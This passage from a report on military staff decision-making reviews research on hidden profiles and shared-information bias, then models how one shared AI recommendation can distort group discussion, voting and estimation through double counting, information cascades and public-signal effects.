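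That conclusion is hard to reconcile with Faulmüller's study, in which only a quarter of participants chose correctly once they had formed a preference, even though they had all three lists and as much time as they wanted. The fixed values of the ratings probably explain the difference. A student could forget that a rating was negative but could not decide that it mattered less than it seemed to, and 93 percent of groups in the second experiment chose a candidate with the highest total on their checklist. Facts about a road or a bridge have no fixed values, so people can play them down more easily.

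Officers can bring their documents, so forgetting should be less of a problem for them than it was for the students. A unique fact can still be wrong for other reasons. If the engineer misreads the load limit of the southern bridge, only someone else who has seen the survey can catch the mistake.

### Members with goals of their own

All the experiments described so far gave members a common aim. In the priced version, everyone in a group earned the same amount from the same choice. The groups filled in 60 percent of their checklists completely, and none left out more than 29 percent of the characteristics, so deliberate silence cannot explain their failures. A group can therefore miss a hidden profile even when all its members are honest and want the same result.

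Wittenbaum, Hollingshead and Botero (2004) argued that research on hidden profiles had taken cooperation for granted, and that members often choose what to mention with their own goals in mind. Their argument is theoretical, and they did not measure how often this happens. Faulmüller and her colleagues cite them when noting that members of everyday groups usually have some reasons to help the group decide well and others to pursue their own interests. They also report an experiment by Toma and Butera (2009) in which people who were competing were more reluctant to give up their first preference than people who were cooperating, so competition can harm a decision even after members have shared what they know.

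The sections of a staff share a mission but compete for vehicles, engineers and the commander's attention. An engineer who wants to save his only heavy bridge for a later operation could leave it out of a discussion about the southern route. Whether and how often officers do this is conjecture. It would be hard to detect, because colleagues cannot easily tell whether someone has concealed a fact, forgotten it or kept quiet to avoid contradicting the prevailing view.

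### What a better discussion can reach

The chair of the meeting controls some of these causes directly, and can ask for facts before recommendations so that officers do not stop listening once they know where the others stand. In the three studies of structured discussion described earlier, this order did not make groups talk more evenly about shared and unique facts. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt measured the quality of the decision instead, and found that the order did affect it.

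The chair can also have someone write every fact down under the option it concerns. In *Listing and Structuring of Discussion Content* (Voigtlaender, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt, 2009), people who listed and organised all the information this way were more likely to identify both the best and the worst option. They worked alone, so the study did not test whether a written list would also overcome pressure from a majority. If officers bring the report itself instead of relying on memory, colleagues can check it, which should reduce simple errors and may give a unique fact some of the credibility it otherwise lacks.

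Errors in the report itself have to be addressed before the meeting. Lightle and colleagues recommend some duplication of effort, so that more than one person knows each important fact. On a military staff, a second officer could read the bridge survey. Duplication would also limit deliberate withholding, since the engineer could no longer keep the bridge out of the discussion by himself. A chair can ask whether anyone has something to add, but an officer who gains by silence can say no. To remove that incentive, the commander would have to change what the sections gain or lose from the plan.

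Preferences are the hardest to deal with in the meeting because officers have already formed them by then. Most of Faulmüller's participants kept a choice they had made a few minutes earlier even after hearing every fact, whereas people who saw everything before choosing did almost as well as those with one complete list. The most useful time to act is therefore before each officer settles on a course of action, which may also be when officers first read an AI system's recommendation.

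## How strong the effect is, and whether it holds among professionals

The size of the effect matters because reorganising how officers prepare for a meeting takes time that a headquarters may not have. Single experiments are a poor guide to it because their results vary widely. Stasser and Titus's divided groups succeeded 18 percent of the time, while all 12 of Lightle's groups succeeded once they could keep their papers. Three teams of researchers have carried out meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. All three found that groups talk more about shared facts than unique ones, but they measured different things and give different impressions of how serious the bias is.

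### What sharing is worth to a team

Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch's 2009 meta-analysis, *Information Sharing and Team Performance*, combined 72 studies covering 4,795 groups. It separated two things that researchers had been calling information sharing. "Uniqueness" is how much a group discusses facts that only one member held beforehand. "Openness" is how freely members talk about their work, including goals and progress, regardless of who knew what.

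Both went with better team performance, but uniqueness had the stronger correlation, at 0.50 compared with 0.32. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. To put these figures in plainer terms, suppose somebody ranks a large number of teams by how much they share and then by how well they perform. If both measures follow a bell curve and r is the correlation, the chance that a team in the top half of one ranking is also in the top half of the other is

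1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

With no relationship, the chance is 50 percent. With a correlation of 0.50, it is 67 percent.

| Relationship | Studies | Correlation | Top half on sharing also in top half on performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussing unique facts, and performance | 25 | 0.50 | 67% |
| Talking openly, and performance | 19 | 0.32 | 60% |
| Either kind of sharing, and quality of decisions | 31 | 0.45 | 65% |
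| Either kind of sharing, and objective results | 8 | 0.21 | 57% |

The last row covers results such as profits, market growth or the score in a computer simulation. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch suggest that the relationship is weaker there because a team has less control over such outcomes than over its own behaviour. The same should apply to a military staff, because its plan is only one of the things that decide a battle. But six of the eight studies in this row measured openness, which may partly explain the weaker relationship.

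The relationship was stronger for hidden profiles with a demonstrably correct answer (0.53) than for other kinds of task (about 0.36), although the margins of error overlap. Discussing unique facts was more closely related to performance in structured discussions (0.46) than in free ones (0.34).

Other results are less encouraging for a staff of specialists. Teams shared more information when their members were similar to one another (a correlation of 0.22) and when more of the members could have found the right answer without discussion (0.52, from only four studies). Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch conclude that teams share least when they most need to. Cooperative teams also shared more (0.57), but most of those studies only measured cooperation and sharing together, so sharing may have made the teams cooperative rather than the reverse.

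### How large the bias is

Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch measured the shared-information bias across 23 studies with 901 groups. They found a correlation of 0.69 between whether information was shared and how much groups discussed it. They doubled the correlation to get a difference of 1.38 standard deviations, while the usual conversion formula gives about 1.9. Both differences are very large. If two groups were picked at random, the first group's shared facts would have received more discussion than the second group's unique facts about 84 percent of the time on the lower figure and 91 percent on the higher one.

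A year later, Reimer and colleagues combined 45 results from 20 publications in which researchers had varied whether facts were shared. They also found that groups favoured shared facts, but by less than expected. The two conclusions can both be true, because Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch compared groups with an equal split of time between shared and unshared facts, and a bias that is large by that standard can still be smaller than predicted.

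The collective sampling formula described earlier gives one such prediction. In the 1989 experiment by Stasser, Taylor and Hanna, groups of six who talked freely mentioned 13 percent of their unique facts and 45 percent of their shared ones. If each person who knows a fact has a 13 percent chance of mentioning it, the formula predicts that six people will mention 57 percent of the facts they all know. In structured discussions, the groups mentioned 23 percent of the unique facts and 67 percent of the shared ones, compared with a predicted 79 percent. The groups favoured shared facts heavily in both conditions, but less than six people speaking independently would have. This shortfall could arise if members all tend to leave out the same dull facts.

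Reimer and colleagues found a weaker bias when groups had few options, less than 30 minutes, or a hidden profile rather than equally attractive options. The effect of time is puzzling because in Larson's model unique facts come up late, so short discussions should be more biased. Researchers who allow more time may also set more complicated tasks, and the two are hard to separate when comparing studies.

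Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch's 2009 meta-analysis based its estimate of the bias on hidden-profile tasks alone. The meta-analysis by Reimer and colleagues found the bias weaker in those tasks than in choices between equally attractive options, so the choice of tasks can't explain why the 2009 estimate was so large. Both meta-analyses may reflect the same tendency, for the bias to be stronger when a task has no demonstrable answer. In the 2009 analysis, the correlation was 0.86 for tasks that called for a judgement and 0.62 for tasks with a demonstrable answer, and a choice between equally attractive options has none either. The 0.86 is based on only four studies, but it is the more relevant figure for a staff.

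Lu, Yuan and McLeod's 2012 meta-analysis of 65 studies examined how often groups choose correctly, which matters more to a commander than how they divide their talking time. It found that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had all the information, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, a study that measured group members' heart rates during a hidden-profile task. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, report that the meta-analysis also found substantially more discussion of shared facts than unique ones, which is consistent with the other findings.

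"Eight times less likely" can refer to percentages or to odds. In the student-president experiment, 83 percent of the fully informed groups chose the best candidate. Dividing that percentage by eight gives a success rate of about 10 percent for groups with a hidden profile. Researchers who combine yes-or-no results often compare odds instead, and dividing the odds by eight gives a success rate of about 38 percent. The 18 percent that Stasser and Titus found lies between the two. On either reading, most groups with a hidden profile fail to choose the best option.

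The bias can be moderate even when the failure rate is this high. In the free discussions of 1989, groups never mentioned 87 percent of the unique facts. A group that omits so many will usually miss a hidden profile, even if it omits nearly as large a proportion of its shared facts.

### Whether the laboratory exaggerates the problem

These figures come mainly from experiments in which researchers arranged the facts to mislead. The participants are typically students who have never met, have no ranks, and will not hear about the decision again. An officer could reasonably object that these conditions do not resemble a headquarters.

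Sohrab, Waller and Kaplan (2015) reviewed three decades of the research and judged that the variations on Stasser and Titus's original design had reached maturity. They want researchers to move to new settings that are closer to the changing, complex way teams handle information. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch note a related weakness in their own data. Studies of unique facts have relied more on groups formed for the study, while studies of established teams have tended to ask members how openly they communicate. The highest correlation in the table therefore comes largely from groups of strangers, and much of what is known about real teams concerns openness.

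The facts are also presented artificially. In the standard task, each fact describes only one of the options, such as candidate A's view on visiting hours. When researchers gave groups facts that covered every option on the same point, the groups favoured shared facts less and found the best option more often. A staff's decision matrix also rates every course of action on each criterion, which should help the officers, provided the facts reach the person filling it in.

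Some of the other differences matter less than the objection implies. Lightle and colleagues paid students for choosing well, and the groups that had to work from memory still mostly failed, so indifference to the answer probably doesn't explain the failures. In a 1998 study, Stewart, Billings and Stasser told some groups that each member would later have to discuss the decision with a panel of three people. These groups concentrated less on their unique facts than groups with nobody to answer to. The prospect of a recorded interview may just have made the students nervous, so the result is weak evidence about officers who brief a commander every day, but it does give a reason to doubt that accountability is enough to solve the problem.

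Laboratory experiments can also overstate how well groups perform, because most are designed on the assumption that members cooperate. *Motivated information processing in group decision making*, a review of experiments on competition within groups, questions that assumption. Staff sections with competing aims could do worse than cooperative students.

Experiments arrange the facts misleadingly because only a hidden profile distinguishes groups that pool their information from groups that don't. In a manifest profile, where shared and unique facts agree, a group will probably choose well even if it pools nothing. The success rates therefore apply only to decisions with a hidden profile. Sharing itself seems to be useful more widely, since Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch found that it was also associated with better performance in tasks without one.

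### How often real decisions take this form

An experiment can't show how common hidden profiles are, because the researcher creates them. Brodbeck and colleagues suggested in 2007 that manifest profiles occur more often than hidden ones.

The two-route example shows why that is plausible. Of the staff's eight facts, five favour South and three favour North, and four of the eight are known to everyone. Suppose those four are chosen at random. Of the 70 possible sets of four, only five contain all three facts for North. Every officer prefers North only in those five cases, so the staff would face a hidden profile about 7 percent of the time. In the other 93 percent, at least three of the four officers would prefer South before any discussion, and a simple vote would give the right answer.

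If a staff in this position failed 82 percent of its hidden profiles, as Stasser and Titus's groups did, it would choose wrongly for this reason in about 6 out of 100 decisions. That is much less alarming than 82 percent, but it could still be too high for life-and-death decisions.

The 7 percent figure assumes that chance determines which facts everybody knows, which is rarely true in a headquarters. Facts that support the plan the commander already favours may circulate more widely than facts against it. The shared facts would then point towards that plan more often than they would by chance, and hidden profiles would be more common, though how much more common is conjecture.

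Siebe (2024), in *Modelling the prevalence of hidden profiles with complex argument structures*, simulated groups whose arguments depend on one another, and found that many possible argument structures produce a hidden profile even when the members have no information in common. Suppose an intelligence officer knows that enemy patrols have left the southern valley, and therefore prefers the southern route. The engineer knows that the southern bridge is strong and that this enemy mines every road it abandons. He doesn't know that patrols were ever in the valley, so he prefers the southern route too. Neither realises that the road is probably mined until they combine what they know.

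Counting points for and against each route would miss this case, because knowing about the mines reverses whether the fact about the patrols counts for or against a route. Siebe's result suggests that the simple tasks used in most experiments cover only some of the ways divided knowledge can mislead a group. A simulation can show that such cases are possible, but not how often a staff meets them.

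### Physicians and unequal rank

Medical teams resemble a military staff more than student groups do, because their members have professional training and often differ in seniority. Expertise did not remove the bias in the three-physician teams that Larson and colleagues studied in 1996. The teams were more likely to discuss shared facts about a patient than facts only one physician knew, and they brought up the shared facts earlier.

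In a second study with physicians in 1998, Larson and colleagues also measured the quality of the diagnoses. Teams that pooled more of their unique information were more accurate overall, while pooling more shared information made no such difference. The leaders asked more questions than their colleagues. They also repeated more shared information from the start and, over time, more unique information. Repeating either kind of information affected the bias in the teams' diagnoses, but not their accuracy. A leader may therefore help more by asking questions that bring out unique information than by summarizing what the team has already said.

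Christensen, Larson and colleagues (2000), in *Decision Making of Clinical Teams*, tested 24 teams with a clear order of rank: a resident (a doctor training in a specialty), a more junior intern and a third-year medical student. Each member separately watched a different version of a videotaped interview with an actor playing a patient. Some symptoms appeared in all three versions and others in only one. In half of the cases, the correct diagnosis depended on information that only one member had seen.

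The teams mentioned shared information significantly more often than unshared information, and they made more wrong diagnoses in the hidden-profile cases than in the others. Having a senior member was not enough to prevent this. But the researchers assembled the teams for the study, so the members lacked the shared history of a real ward team or an established staff. The patients were also invented, so no one's health was at risk.

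Rank affects who feels free to mention a unique fact. High-status members talk more about unique information than others do, according to the review cited earlier, but an experiment by Wittenbaum in 2000 suggests a more modest effect. She gave some members practice at choosing job candidates and told the rest of the group about their experience. The experienced members mentioned shared and unique facts equally often, whereas the inexperienced ones favoured shared facts. However, the experienced members mentioned no more unique facts than their colleagues did and simply spent less time on shared ones.

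Part of the reason was that members who felt competent at the task were more willing to mention facts that nobody could confirm. Their colleagues also accepted unique facts more readily from an experienced member and gave those facts more weight. A headquarters already gives its officers some of this standing by naming each section after its field. On a question about bridges, the engineer may have the highest status in the room, even if he is a captain among colonels. He could lose this advantage when his fact concerns somebody else's field, for example if one of his survey teams has seen enemy vehicles that the intelligence section has not reported.

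That last step is an inference, because none of these experiments used military officers or intelligence analysts, and the physicians differ from them in ways that could matter. A diagnosis has a correct answer, which tends to reduce the bias, while a staff usually has to make a judgement. Military rank also carries more formal authority than a resident has over a student. That authority could help if a chief of staff uses it to draw facts out of junior officers, or do harm if they wait to hear the chief's opinion before speaking.

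## How one AI recommendation can act as shared information

Suppose that, on the morning of the meeting, all four officers in the two-route example receive the same recommendation from an AI system. The system can read only the headquarters' common files, which contain the four facts that every officer already knows. Three of those facts favour the northern route and one favours the southern, so the system recommends the northern route. That is the right conclusion from those files, and each officer had already reached it alone.

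The system is a common AI source, meaning one AI system whose output all members of a group see or consult before or during a decision. Tools that draw on every staff section's data are a different case, covered later in this report. The system here gives the officers no new facts, but it could still affect their decision.

An AI recommendation could act as shared information in four ways. It repeats the facts that all the officers share, so those facts are sure to come up. The recommendation may look like new evidence, although it follows from facts the officers already have. Everyone arrives having read the same preference. An officer who argues for South, the option the AI did not recommend, has to contradict the system as well as his colleagues.

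### What the recommendation adds to the count

Repetition alone can change which option leads. When officers had a 0.4 chance of mentioning each fact, they gave South the lead in about 28 percent of meetings, partly because some of North's points went unmentioned. When the chair opened by reading out the AI's accurate summary, all four shared facts came up every time, and South led in 18 percent of meetings.

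The AI's recommendation can lower the odds that South leads much further. Suppose the officers treat "the AI recommends North" as one more advantage of the northern route. North then starts the discussion with four points and South with one, so South leads only if all four unique facts come up. The chance of that is 0.4^4, or 2.6 percent.

| What the officers do with the AI output | South leads | Tie | North leads |
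|---|---|---|---|
| They have no AI output | 28% | 32% | 40% |
| They hear its summary but ignore the verdict | 18% | 35% | 48% |
| They use the verdict only to break ties | 18% | none | 82% |
| They count the verdict as one more point for North | 3% | 15% | 82% |

These figures illustrate a mechanism and do not estimate how often a real staff would go wrong. The value 0.4 and the assumption that a verdict is worth exactly one fact are both invented. But Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) did see groups use an AI's verdict to break ties, as they report in *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*

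Full pooling would still lead the staff to the right choice, because South leads 5 to 4 once the officers have mentioned every fact. But for South to have an even chance of leading, each officer would need a 0.84 chance of mentioning a given fact, compared with 0.61 when they ignore the verdict. If they gave the verdict the weight of two facts, even full pooling would end in a 5 to 5 tie.

A recommendation could also spoil decisions that would otherwise be easy. Suppose again that chance determines which four of the eight facts are in the common files. In 30 of the 70 possible cases, the files contain two facts for each route. Three of the four officers then hold a unique fact for South and prefer it by 3 to 2, so a simple vote gives the right answer. If the AI, which has only the common files, recommends North and the officers count that as another fact, those three officers are each left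 with a 3 to 3 tie, and the fourth prefers North. An AI that broke ties in the files at random would cause this in 21 percent of decisions, three times the 7 percent that are already hidden profiles. In another 21 percent, it would recommend South and reinforce the right choice.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Strictly, the AI's recommendation should add no weight in this example. An officer who already knows the northern route's three advantages learns nothing more about the roads when the system recommends North because of those same advantages. Treating the recommendation as another reason to choose North counts those advantages twice.

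Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, tested whether people make this mistake when they know exactly how their sources overlap. Participants estimated how many items were in an imaginary container and earned money for accuracy. Four computers, A to D, each produced an independent estimate of equal quality. Some participants saw all four estimates, while others saw A's estimate and its average with each of the other three.

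In one round the computers' estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, so participants with overlapping sources saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. The instructions explained where these numbers came from, and participants had five minutes, enough time to work back to the original four and average them to 7.75. Someone who averages the four messages instead gets 9.88, because A's estimate of 12 then carries 62.5 percent of the weight rather than 25 percent.

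Enke and Zimmermann measured double counting on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (averaging the messages without correcting for the overlap). The median was 0.68 among the 47 participants with overlapping messages and 0.05 among the 47 who saw the separate estimates. Higher payments hardly changed either figure. Most individuals were close to 0 or 1, so people seem either to notice the overlap or to miss it.

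A commander could face the same structure. Computer A corresponds to the AI, and the three averages correspond to briefings from three officers, each of whom averages their own estimate with the AI's. If the commander gives the AI output and the three briefings equal weight, the AI's estimate makes up 62.5 percent of the conclusion, because it is included in all four.

The mistake almost disappeared when participants had only two messages to combine. It also became rare when they worked with both overlapping and separate sources, which drew attention to the difference. Enke and Zimmermann conclude that most people can do the arithmetic but don't notice that they need to. That is fairly encouraging for a staff, provided somebody knows which facts the AI's recommendation is based on.

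Experts can also double-count information that they share with an AI. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 professional radiologists diagnose patients from chest X-rays, with and without an AI system's predictions. In the model that best fitted their behaviour, the radiologists treated the AI's prediction and their own reading as independent, although both came partly from the same image. In that model, they also gave the AI too little weight overall. A staff that says it is sceptical of AI could therefore still treat an AI's restatement of the staff's own files as confirmation.

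### A preference that everyone has read

Officers who count the verdict enter the meeting favouring North by 4 to 2 instead of 3 to 2. Without the verdict, South leads in every officer's count once three of the four have shared their unique facts. With it, those three are still tied at 4 to 4, and only the officer who hasn't spoken favours South. Each officer has to hear from all three of his colleagues before he switches to South.

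With the verdict, weaker preference-consistent evaluation is also enough to keep him on the northern route. Without it, an officer who had heard all eight facts stayed with North if he gave the southern points a weight of 0.6 or less. If he also counts the verdict, he stays with North at a weight of 0.8 or less.

People who object may also suffer for it personally. *Similarity of Information and Collective Action* (2024) models a committee whose members vote on whether to raise interest rates. The public sees each vote and wants no change, so voting for a rise leaves a member worse off in some way, whatever the evidence. An officer who argues against a recommendation that everyone has read may be in a similar position, especially if his superior has praised the system. Whether officers experience it that way is conjecture.

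Speaking up is less useful once there is a verdict, even if it is no harder. Without the verdict, the engineer's remark about the southern bridge puts South in the lead if exactly two of the other three unique facts come up, which has a 29 percent chance. If everyone counts the verdict, all three must come up, which has a 6 percent chance. An engineer who would rather not contradict his colleagues could reasonably decide that the remark is not worth making. If all four officers reasoned this way, and the chance of mentioning a southern fact fell from 0.4 to 0.3, South would lead in less than 1 percent of meetings.

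### How much weight the verdict deserves

So far the AI has worked only from facts the officers already had, so its verdict has deserved no weight. This assumption is harsh, because a system might have other data or judge the same data better than the officers do. Economists study such cases with models in which everyone observes one public signal and each person also has a private signal. The question is then how much the group should rely on the public signal.

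Suppose seven officers must choose between two plans. Each officer's private judgement is right 65 percent of the time. An AI system is right 75 percent of the time, and everyone sees its recommendation. All errors are independent, so one mistake makes no other more likely.

If the officers ignore the AI and vote, they choose correctly whenever at least four of the seven are right. The chance that exactly k of them are right is C(7,k) × 0.65^k × 0.35^(7−k), where C(7,k) is the number of ways to choose k officers out of seven. Adding this up for k = 4, 5, 6 and 7 gives 80.0 percent, so the vote is more reliable than either a single officer or the AI.

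To combine the vote with the AI's recommendation, the group has to weight each source by its accuracy. The correct weight for a source that is right with probability q is the logarithm of its odds, ln(q/(1−q)). This is 0.62 for an officer and 1.10 for the AI, so the AI's recommendation counts as about 1.8 officers' votes. The group should follow the AI if the officers oppose it by one vote (4 to 3) and overrule it if they oppose it by three or more (5 to 2 or wider).

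Under this rule, when the AI is right, the group is also right as long as at least three officers agree with it. The chance of that is 94.4 percent. When the AI is wrong, at least five officers have to be right, and the chance is 53.2 percent. Overall, the group succeeds with probability

0.75 × 0.944 + 0.25 × 0.532 = 0.841

The calculation is the same for other levels of accuracy.

| AI is right | Defer to the AI | Vote without it | Weigh both correctly | Overrule the AI if |
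|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 80.0% | 80.0% | four or more officers disagree |
| 75% | 75% | 80.0% | 84.1% | five or more disagree |
| 85% | 85% | 80.0% | 88.3% | five or more disagree |
| 95% | 95% | 80.0% | 95.3% | six or more disagree |

An AI that is right 75 percent of the time adds four percentage points to the accuracy the officers can achieve by voting, but they lose five points if they simply follow it.

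An officer who disagrees with the AI and considers only their two judgements has good reason to switch to the AI's answer, which is right in 62 percent of such cases. If all seven officers reason this way, they all vote for the AI's choice. The commander then sees a unanimous staff, which is right 75 percent of the time. Switching makes each officer more accurate but the group less accurate, because the seven private judgements no longer affect the group's answer.

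Kawamura and Vlaseros (2017), in *Expert Information and Majority Decisions*, proved that all voters following the public signal is a stable outcome. When everyone else follows it, one voter cannot change the result and so has no reason to deviate. Everyone voting on their private judgement is unstable if the public signal is more accurate than each voter's own judgement. In that case, a single vote matters only when the others are evenly split. An even split gives no evidence about which option is right, so the voter does best to follow the public signal.

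### When the same files mislead everyone

The model's most favourable assumption is that errors are independent. In a headquarters, the officers and the AI use many of the same files, so a gap or error in those files can mislead all of them at once.

Suppose the common files point to the right choice in four decisions out of five. In those decisions, each officer is right 75 percent of the time and the AI 90 percent. In the rest, the files mislead, and each officer is right 25 percent of the time and the AI 15 percent. Across all decisions, each officer is still right 65 percent of the time and the AI 75 percent.

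| | Independent errors | Errors linked through the common files |
|---|---|---|
| Defer to the AI | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Vote without it | 80.0% | 75.8% |
| Weigh both correctly | 84.1% | 78.1% |

The officers lose most of their advantage over the AI, and combining the two sources improves on deferring by only three points instead of nine. When the files are misleading, even the best weighting of the eight verdicts is right in fewer than 5 percent of cases.

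Hidden profiles belong to this last group of decisions. In the two-route example, all four officers and the AI choose North, so no system of weighting their choices can produce a decision for South. The public-signal model assumes that an officer's vote reflects what he alone knows, but in a hidden profile the shared facts have already outweighed that knowledge.

Common sources can also link separate headquarters. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, argue that shared AI systems reduce the variety of thinking that commanders need to recognise deception and surprise, a problem they call "algorithmic monoculture". They do not measure the effect. In the model's terms, a division that receives the same recommendation from three brigades should ask whether all three used the same system before it treats their agreement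 as confirmation.

### Committees with an expert signal

Kawamura and Vlaseros also ran the closest laboratory test of the public-signal model. At the University of Edinburgh, participants voted on whether a prize was in a blue or a yellow box. Each received a private signal that was right 65 percent of the time. In some committees, everyone also saw a public signal that was right 70 percent of the time. The researchers think of this signal as expert advice, but participants saw it labeled only "public information". Committees had seven or fifteen members, made 60 decisions, and learned the right answer and the vote count after each one.

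The public signal was only slightly more accurate than a private one, and Kawamura and Vlaseros designed the experiment so that committees would make worse decisions if every member simply followed the public signal. Under the voting rule that works best when everyone uses it, members whose two signals disagreed would vote for their private signal 94 percent of the time in committees of seven and 97 percent in committees of fifteen. In the experiment, they did so 35 percent of the time in the smaller committees and 31 percent in the larger ones, and 60 rounds of feedback hardly changed this.

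| | Seven members | Fifteen members |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that matched the public signal | 97.8% | 100% |
| Correct decisions with the public signal | 73.9% | 70.0% |
| Correct decisions without it | 70.0% | 82.8% |

In the committees of fifteen, access to better information lowered accuracy by almost 13 percentage points, a statistically significant drop. The committees of seven showed no significant difference, partly because those without the public signal did worse than they should have. Their members voted against their private signal 15 percent of the time, for no good reason, which reduced their accuracy from a possible 80 percent to 70. The evidence of harm therefore comes from groups larger than many staff meetings.

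Two variations help explain why members followed the public signal. When it was right only 60 percent of the time, members of the larger committees voted for their private signal in 82 percent of the cases where the two disagreed. So they had followed the 70 percent signal because it was more accurate than their own, not merely because everyone shared it. In the other variation, the researchers explained the 70 percent signal once at the start and left it off the decision screen. Members then voted for their private signal in 60 percent of disagreements, about twice as often as when the screen showed the public one. The committees' decisions still matched the public signal 92 percent of the time.

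Afterwards, Kawamura and Vlaseros paid participants to say whether a computer should vote using the public signal alone or all fifteen private signals. The private signals together would be right 89 percent of the time, but only 40 percent of the participants who had used the 70 percent public signal chose the private signals. Many people evidently underestimate how accurate a group of moderately accurate individuals can be. Participants who answered correctly, both here and for a 60 percent signal, had followed their private signal in 46 percent of the cases where it conflicted with the public one, compared with 21 percent for everyone else, but they were a minority and could not change the result.

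The experiment only partly resembles a military staff. Participants could not speak to one another, so it shows how a public signal affects voting but not how it affects discussion. Discussion might help, because members could learn how many of them disagree with the signal. The participants' private signals were also only colours, whereas an engineer can explain why the bridge matters. Participants also knew exactly how accurate each signal was, but officers rarely will.

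### Estimates and the wish to agree

Much staff work produces numbers, such as the hours a column will need, and here the wish to agree with colleagues can add to the influence of a public signal. The standard model comes from Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, who had financial markets and central banks in mind. Each person sees a public and a private signal and wants to be close both to the truth and to what everyone else does. Let r, a number between 0 and 1, be the importance of matching the others. Let α be the precision of the public signal and β that of each private signal, where precision is 1 divided by the variance of the error. Each person then gives the public signal a weight of

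α / (α + β(1 − r))

If nobody cares about matching the others (r = 0), each signal is weighted by its precision, so two equally precise signals get half each. The weight on the public signal rises to two thirds at r = 0.5 and to 83 percent at r = 0.8. This happens even when officers understand both signals correctly. An officer knows that his colleagues have seen the AI's figure but not his, so the AI's figure is the better guide to what they will say.

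The extra weight does harm only under certain conditions. Suppose an officer's own estimate is typically off by two hours and the AI's by three, and r is 0.75. The formula gives the AI a weight of 64 percent, although the most accurate weighting would give it 31 percent. The average squared error is then 4.2, slightly worse than the 4.0 the officers would achieve without the AI. With a weight of 31 percent, it would be 2.8.

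In general, the public signal leaves people worse off than no signal only if α is less than (2r − 1)β. This requires that matching matter more than accuracy and that the public signal be less precise than a private one. In a working paper on this result, the economist Svensson concluded that more public information is good except in very special circumstances. He added that people are better off with the public signal whenever it is as precise as their own.

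Morris and Shin also assume that matching others' actions benefits the individual but not the group. For a staff this is often false. If the fuel point and the artillery both plan for a column arriving at noon, their agreement is useful even if the column is an hour late. The assumption fits better when officers agree only to avoid standing out. Behaviour may also differ from the theory. Kawamura and Vlaseros cite a 2014 experiment by Cornand and Heinemann in which participants gave the public signal less weight than the model predicts.

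Another result in the same paper doesn't assume that people want to agree, and it is probably more relevant to a staff that averages its estimates. Morris and Shin point out that averaging tends to cancel out private errors but not an error in the public signal. For n people, the public signal should therefore have a weight of only α/(α + nβ).

Suppose seven officers and an AI each produce estimates that are typically off by two hours, with independent errors. The average of the officers' estimates is typically off by 45 minutes. Each officer then moves halfway towards the AI's figure, which is the best weighting for someone who has only those two estimates. Each officer's estimate improves, but their average is now typically off by 64 minutes, which is worse than without the AI, because every estimate now includes half of the AI's error. If the group instead weighted all eight original estimates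 equally, the average would typically be off by 42 minutes.

Morris and Shin add that people have less reason to collect private information if they expect to give it little weight. An engineer who thinks the AI's estimate will settle the matter might not send a team to survey the bridge. Nobody on the staff would then have the unique information a survey could have provided, so discussion could not bring it out.

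### Officers who speak in turn

A group can also lose private information because its members hear one another's choices in sequence, which economists call an information cascade. Suppose each officer announces only which plan he prefers, and each officer's judgement is right 65 percent of the time. If the first two choose the same plan, a third officer who privately disagrees has two judgements against his one. He does best to join them, and so does everyone after him, so their announcements add no information.

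The first two officers are both wrong 12 percent of the time. If they disagree, they cancel each other out, and the next two are in the same position. In a long enough line, the officers settle on the right plan with probability

0.65² / (0.65² + 0.35²)

or about 78 percent, assuming that an officer who sees the evidence evenly balanced follows his own judgement. Adding more officers cannot improve this figure, although a simultaneous vote becomes more accurate as the group grows.

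If an AI with 75 percent accuracy gives its recommendation first, the cascade starts immediately. The first officer to speak has more reason to trust the AI than his own judgment, so he repeats its choice whatever he thinks. The second officer learns nothing from him, so he does the same, as does each officer after him. All seven officers agree with the AI, and their shared choice is still only 75 percent accurate.

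*Keep Ballots Secret* (2012), a paper on team decisions by vote, notes that a wrong cascade of this kind depends mainly on private signals being bounded, meaning that nobody ever has evidence strong enough to outweigh the earlier choices. An intelligence officer with a fresh photograph of a collapsed bridge would break the cascade. The model also assumes that people announce only their choices. If officers state the facts behind their preferences, later speakers can combine those facts, and the cascade need not form. A staff that goes round the table asking for recommendations, as many meetings do, is closer to the model than one that asks for facts. The effect is partial even in the laboratory. Kawamura and Vlaseros report that Hung and Plott found some herding, which reduced accuracy, when people voted in sequence.

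### When a staff should defer

All these models also provide an argument for following the AI. If it is right 95 percent of the time and errors are independent, seven officers who are each right 65 percent of the time can raise accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points, even if they weigh everything perfectly. They should overrule the AI in about 2 percent of decisions, and they would be wrong in 42 percent of those. An hour-long meeting could easily be less useful to the staff than an hour of other work.

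When the AI is 95 percent accurate, weighing its advice imperfectly is worse than simply following it. If the officers overruled it whenever five of them disagreed, which is the right rule for a 75 percent AI, their accuracy would fall to 92.4 percent. If they overruled it whenever four disagreed, their accuracy would fall to 80 percent. By Kawamura and Vlaseros's formula, seven such voters who can't confer and all use the same rule do best by simply following the AI once its accuracy reaches 92 percent. For fifteen voters the threshold is 99.3 percent, so larger groups have more to lose by deferring.

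The radiologist study gives some practical support for deferring to the AI. The AI's predictions were more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists, yet seeing them did not improve the radiologists' average accuracy, because it helped when the AI was highly confident but hurt when it was uncertain. Given these mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that hospitals should leave most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, and seldom to a radiologist who has seen the AI's prediction. The study measured accuracy as agreement with a panel of five senior specialists, and the radiologists worked individually, so the result does not apply directly to a staff.

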